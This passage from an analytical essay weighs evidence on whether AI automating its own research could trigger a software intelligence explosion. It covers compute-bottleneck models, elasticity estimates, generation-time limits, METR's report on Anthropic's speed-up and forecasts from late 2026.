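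Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, expresses the objection with a formula that economists use for factories:

pace = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The constant ρ determines how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If today's amounts of both are set to 1 and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the pace of progress can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ) times today's. At ρ = −0.2, unlimited labour makes progress at most 32 times as fast. At ρ = −0.4, roughly what one study found for American manufacturing, the maximum is about 6 times, and at ρ = −1 it is 2 times. Ideas would also keep getting harder to find, so progress would slow once it neared the maximum.

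Davidson thinks ρ for AI research lies between −0.2 and 0. Studies of factories cover small changes in the number of workers, not large increases in how clever they are. More efficient software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips, which a washing-machine factory cannot do with its machines. And AI researchers could look for improvements that need few experiments, such as better instructions and tools for existing models. Davidson still gave only a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute by a factor of 100,000 within a year.

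*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how well compute and researchers substitute for each other at AI companies. It uses data on wages, staff and the price of compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If a company responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes.

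By this measure, labour and compute were substitutes. Each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a 2.6% rise in compute per researcher, which is an elasticity of substitution of 2.6. Any value above 1 means that labour can replace compute well enough to avoid a hard limit.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, not just a certain amount of calculation. Calculation became cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.1. An elasticity cannot be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as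 software improves, in which case even a constant number of human researchers could cause one.

The same 27 observations thus support opposite conclusions and can't show which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for each company's research compute. They assumed it was always a third of the company's training compute, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

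Davidson has a good argument against the pessimistic view that software progress depends on near-frontier experiments. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer of these experiments. If the experiments were indispensable, software progress should have slowed down, and it doesn't seem to have. But this shows only that researchers could manage with somewhat fewer large experiments for each unit of progress. A shortage of large experiments might still slow progress if artificial researchers produced a thousand times as many ideas to test.

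### Small tests and long training runs

Small experiments are much less useful if the best ideas work only on large models. Davidson and James Tillman discuss this problem in Forethought's podcast episode on bottlenecks. Their examples are the transformer and the mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the network. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with compute. A researcher who compared them only at a very small scale might have rejected the transformer.

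An artificial researcher with a small share of a fixed stock of chips could make this mistake often. It could avoid it by testing an idea at several small sizes and extrapolating the trend. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI was predicting the properties of one known design, and choosing between unfamiliar designs may be harder.

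Training also takes time, however good the researchers are. A frontier run can last three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that companies can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten runs. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a company could cut a two-month run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. If companies kept shortening runs this way, training time would shrink towards zero.

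Ord calls the time from one AI system to its improved successor the generation time. Most earlier models ignore it and treat improvement as continuous. Whenever r stays above 1, those models predict that software will become infinitely good by a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord proves that this can't happen if the generation time has a minimum above zero, no matter how much each generation improves. He doubts that the generation time could keep shrinking toward zero, as a singularity would require.

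Suppose each generation takes three months, and successive generations improve software by factors of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. After a year the software is 10^10 times better, and after two years 10^36 times better. This growth is much faster than exponential, but the software is never infinitely good. A singularity would require infinitely many generations in a finite time. If the first generation took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, all of them would be finished within two years. Generation times that keep shrinking may still not shrink fast enough. If they are 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit.

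Hardly anyone expects infinite software, but Ord's result also changes what an explosion would look like. An improvement loop can take decades if it requires a new way of making chips, months if it requires a new training run, or seconds if an AI agent only rewrites its own instructions. The very short loops probably run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would speed up while companies shorten the slower loops, continue at a high but steady rate once those loops can't get any shorter, and then level off near some ceiling.

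This makes the most extreme scenarios less likely but leaves Forethought's forecast mostly intact. Three years of recent progress is roughly a thousandfold gain in effective compute. To match that with four generations in a year, each would have to multiply effective compute by about 5.6. That would be very fast, but each generation could still take three months.

Ord also objects that the artificial researchers in these models become cheaper and more numerous but not necessarily more intelligent. He thinks "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name than "intelligence explosion".

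### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli bases a different model on this criticism. In the standard model, only the total amount of labour counts, so enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible and divides AI progress into efficiency, which is how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI has mastered, and capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

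For an intelligence explosion, both the share of research steps AI can do and its efficiency must improve fast enough. Suppose a project consists of ten equally long steps and AI can do nine of them. Even if AI did its nine instantly, the project would still take a tenth of the original time because people have to do the last step, and making AI more efficient wouldn't shorten it further. But AI that could do every step and never became more efficient would be like a research community that never grows, and its progress would slow as ideas became harder to find.

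Each condition has its own version of r. For efficiency, Tadepalli compares how fast AI gets cheaper at fixed tasks (by a factor of about 2.5 a year) with how fast the leading laboratories' staff grows (by a factor of about 2.4 a year). The ratio of the logarithms of these factors is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work that only people could do before, and that a little under half the growth comes from software. These figures give a value of 3.45, well above the threshold, though the uncertainty range goes down to 0.6.

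In 49% of simulations that allowed for uncertainty in all the inputs, both values exceeded 1. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The figure also leaves out compute for training and experiments, so it doesn't account for the objections about slow training and scarce experiments.

Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations, and its rate of improvement was by far the largest source of uncertainty. That rate is poorly measured, and estimates of software progress vary enough to change the answer completely. The value would be about 2.7 if efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Ho guesses for software in general, but about 0.5 if it grew by a factor of 1.57 a year, as Patel and Han found for small models. Both growth rates are for training, however, while Tadepalli's model depends on the cost of running AI.

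The review *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) concludes that the evidence is consistent with a software explosion, but that AI does not yet contribute enough to research to start one. Its co-authors include Eth, Davidson and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the review isn't independent of the people who proposed the idea.

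According to the review, the evidence suggests diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, but this finding relies on limited data and simplified models. If r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's values after full automation and nothing else interfered, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues find the evidence on compute mixed, expect a lack of data to matter more in some fields than in others, and have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

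The only evidence about tasks that are hard to automate is indirect, and comes from a 2026 economic model by Davidson and colleagues that includes hardware research as well as software. In that model, an explosion can happen even if some tasks always need people, as long as AI takes over the others fast enough. Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion for software alone, finding that the share of work left to people must keep shrinking quickly but never has to reach zero.

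### Is AI research already speeding up?

METR gathered the most detailed evidence from inside a laboratory, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

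Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and puts the overall range at 1.3 to 3 times. METR's measure is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that favours tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

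Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

The essay *Iron Makes Iron* reports another objection from sceptics, that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' abilities. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's finding, which is about training compute. Anthropic may also have had much more compute for experiments, which could account for part of the speed-up. The speed-up would then be weaker evidence of what AI could achieve on fixed hardware.

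In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, but they can be consistent with a twofold speed-up for the whole company. In Davidson and Houlden's model, with l·a = 0.3, 12 times as much labour makes software progress only about 2.1 times as fast, because researchers duplicate work and wait for experiments. The close match is probably a coincidence, but the model explains why a company can speed up much less than its employees do.

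People still direct the research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, which show that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people, and won't necessarily reach that point.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's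 leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may be doing a lot of useful research and still only keep progress at its old pace. The situation may also have changed during the autumn, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely.

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the feedback loop is far too weak to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026), he estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, which puts its strength between 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale where 1 is the threshold. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons: OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, each gain in ability speeds up research by less than the one before, and steady progress takes exponentially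 more money and compute. The same essay reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also concluded that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find.

Naam's figure is far below the historical estimates of r, perhaps partly because it describes the loop as it works now, while the estimates of r are for research that AI has taken over completely. A loop in which people still do essential steps will look weak until AI can do those steps too, the possibility that Tadepalli's capability condition describes.

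Naam also argued that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's report makes that harder to maintain, but its result depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that including the newest of these models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only the public models, someone could still argue that progress jumped once and its underlying rate did not change.

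Even a real doubling of speed would not show that r is above 1. In the model, research speed jumps when AI takes over the research, whatever the value of r, and r affects only what happens afterwards. No laboratory has yet reached that stage, and none has kept its hardware fixed. The recent speed-up is good evidence that AI can do useful research, but much weaker evidence about whether the process would keep accelerating by itself.

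### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* about AI automating its own research, moved its forecasts much earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress down. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of such AI arriving before 2029. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

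Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the same week. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI research is like the kind of mathematics AI has done so well in, because both have many fairly easy discoveries left for anyone persistent enough.

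In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

The forecasts differ partly because they describe different milestones. An AI system could replace the best AI researchers years before machines do every job in the economy, so predicting the first for 2027 doesn't directly contradict predicting the second for 2040. But the forecasts for AI that beats all experts are more comparable, and the AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance before 2028 is well above Erdil's 20% chance before 2029.

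Compute probably explains much of that difference. In 2025, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that a software explosion would stop after improving algorithms at most tenfold, because experiments would become the bottleneck. Someone who accepts this can agree that AI has doubled Anthropic's pace and still expect the gains to reach a limit. The AI Futures Project gives much more weight to the speed-up. METR saw no evidence of an obstacle that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

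Patel's comparison with mathematics is most convincing for the parts of AI research that take little time and computing power to test, such as making existing code run faster. It is weaker for new training methods, because testing one on a frontier model may take months and a large share of a company's chips.
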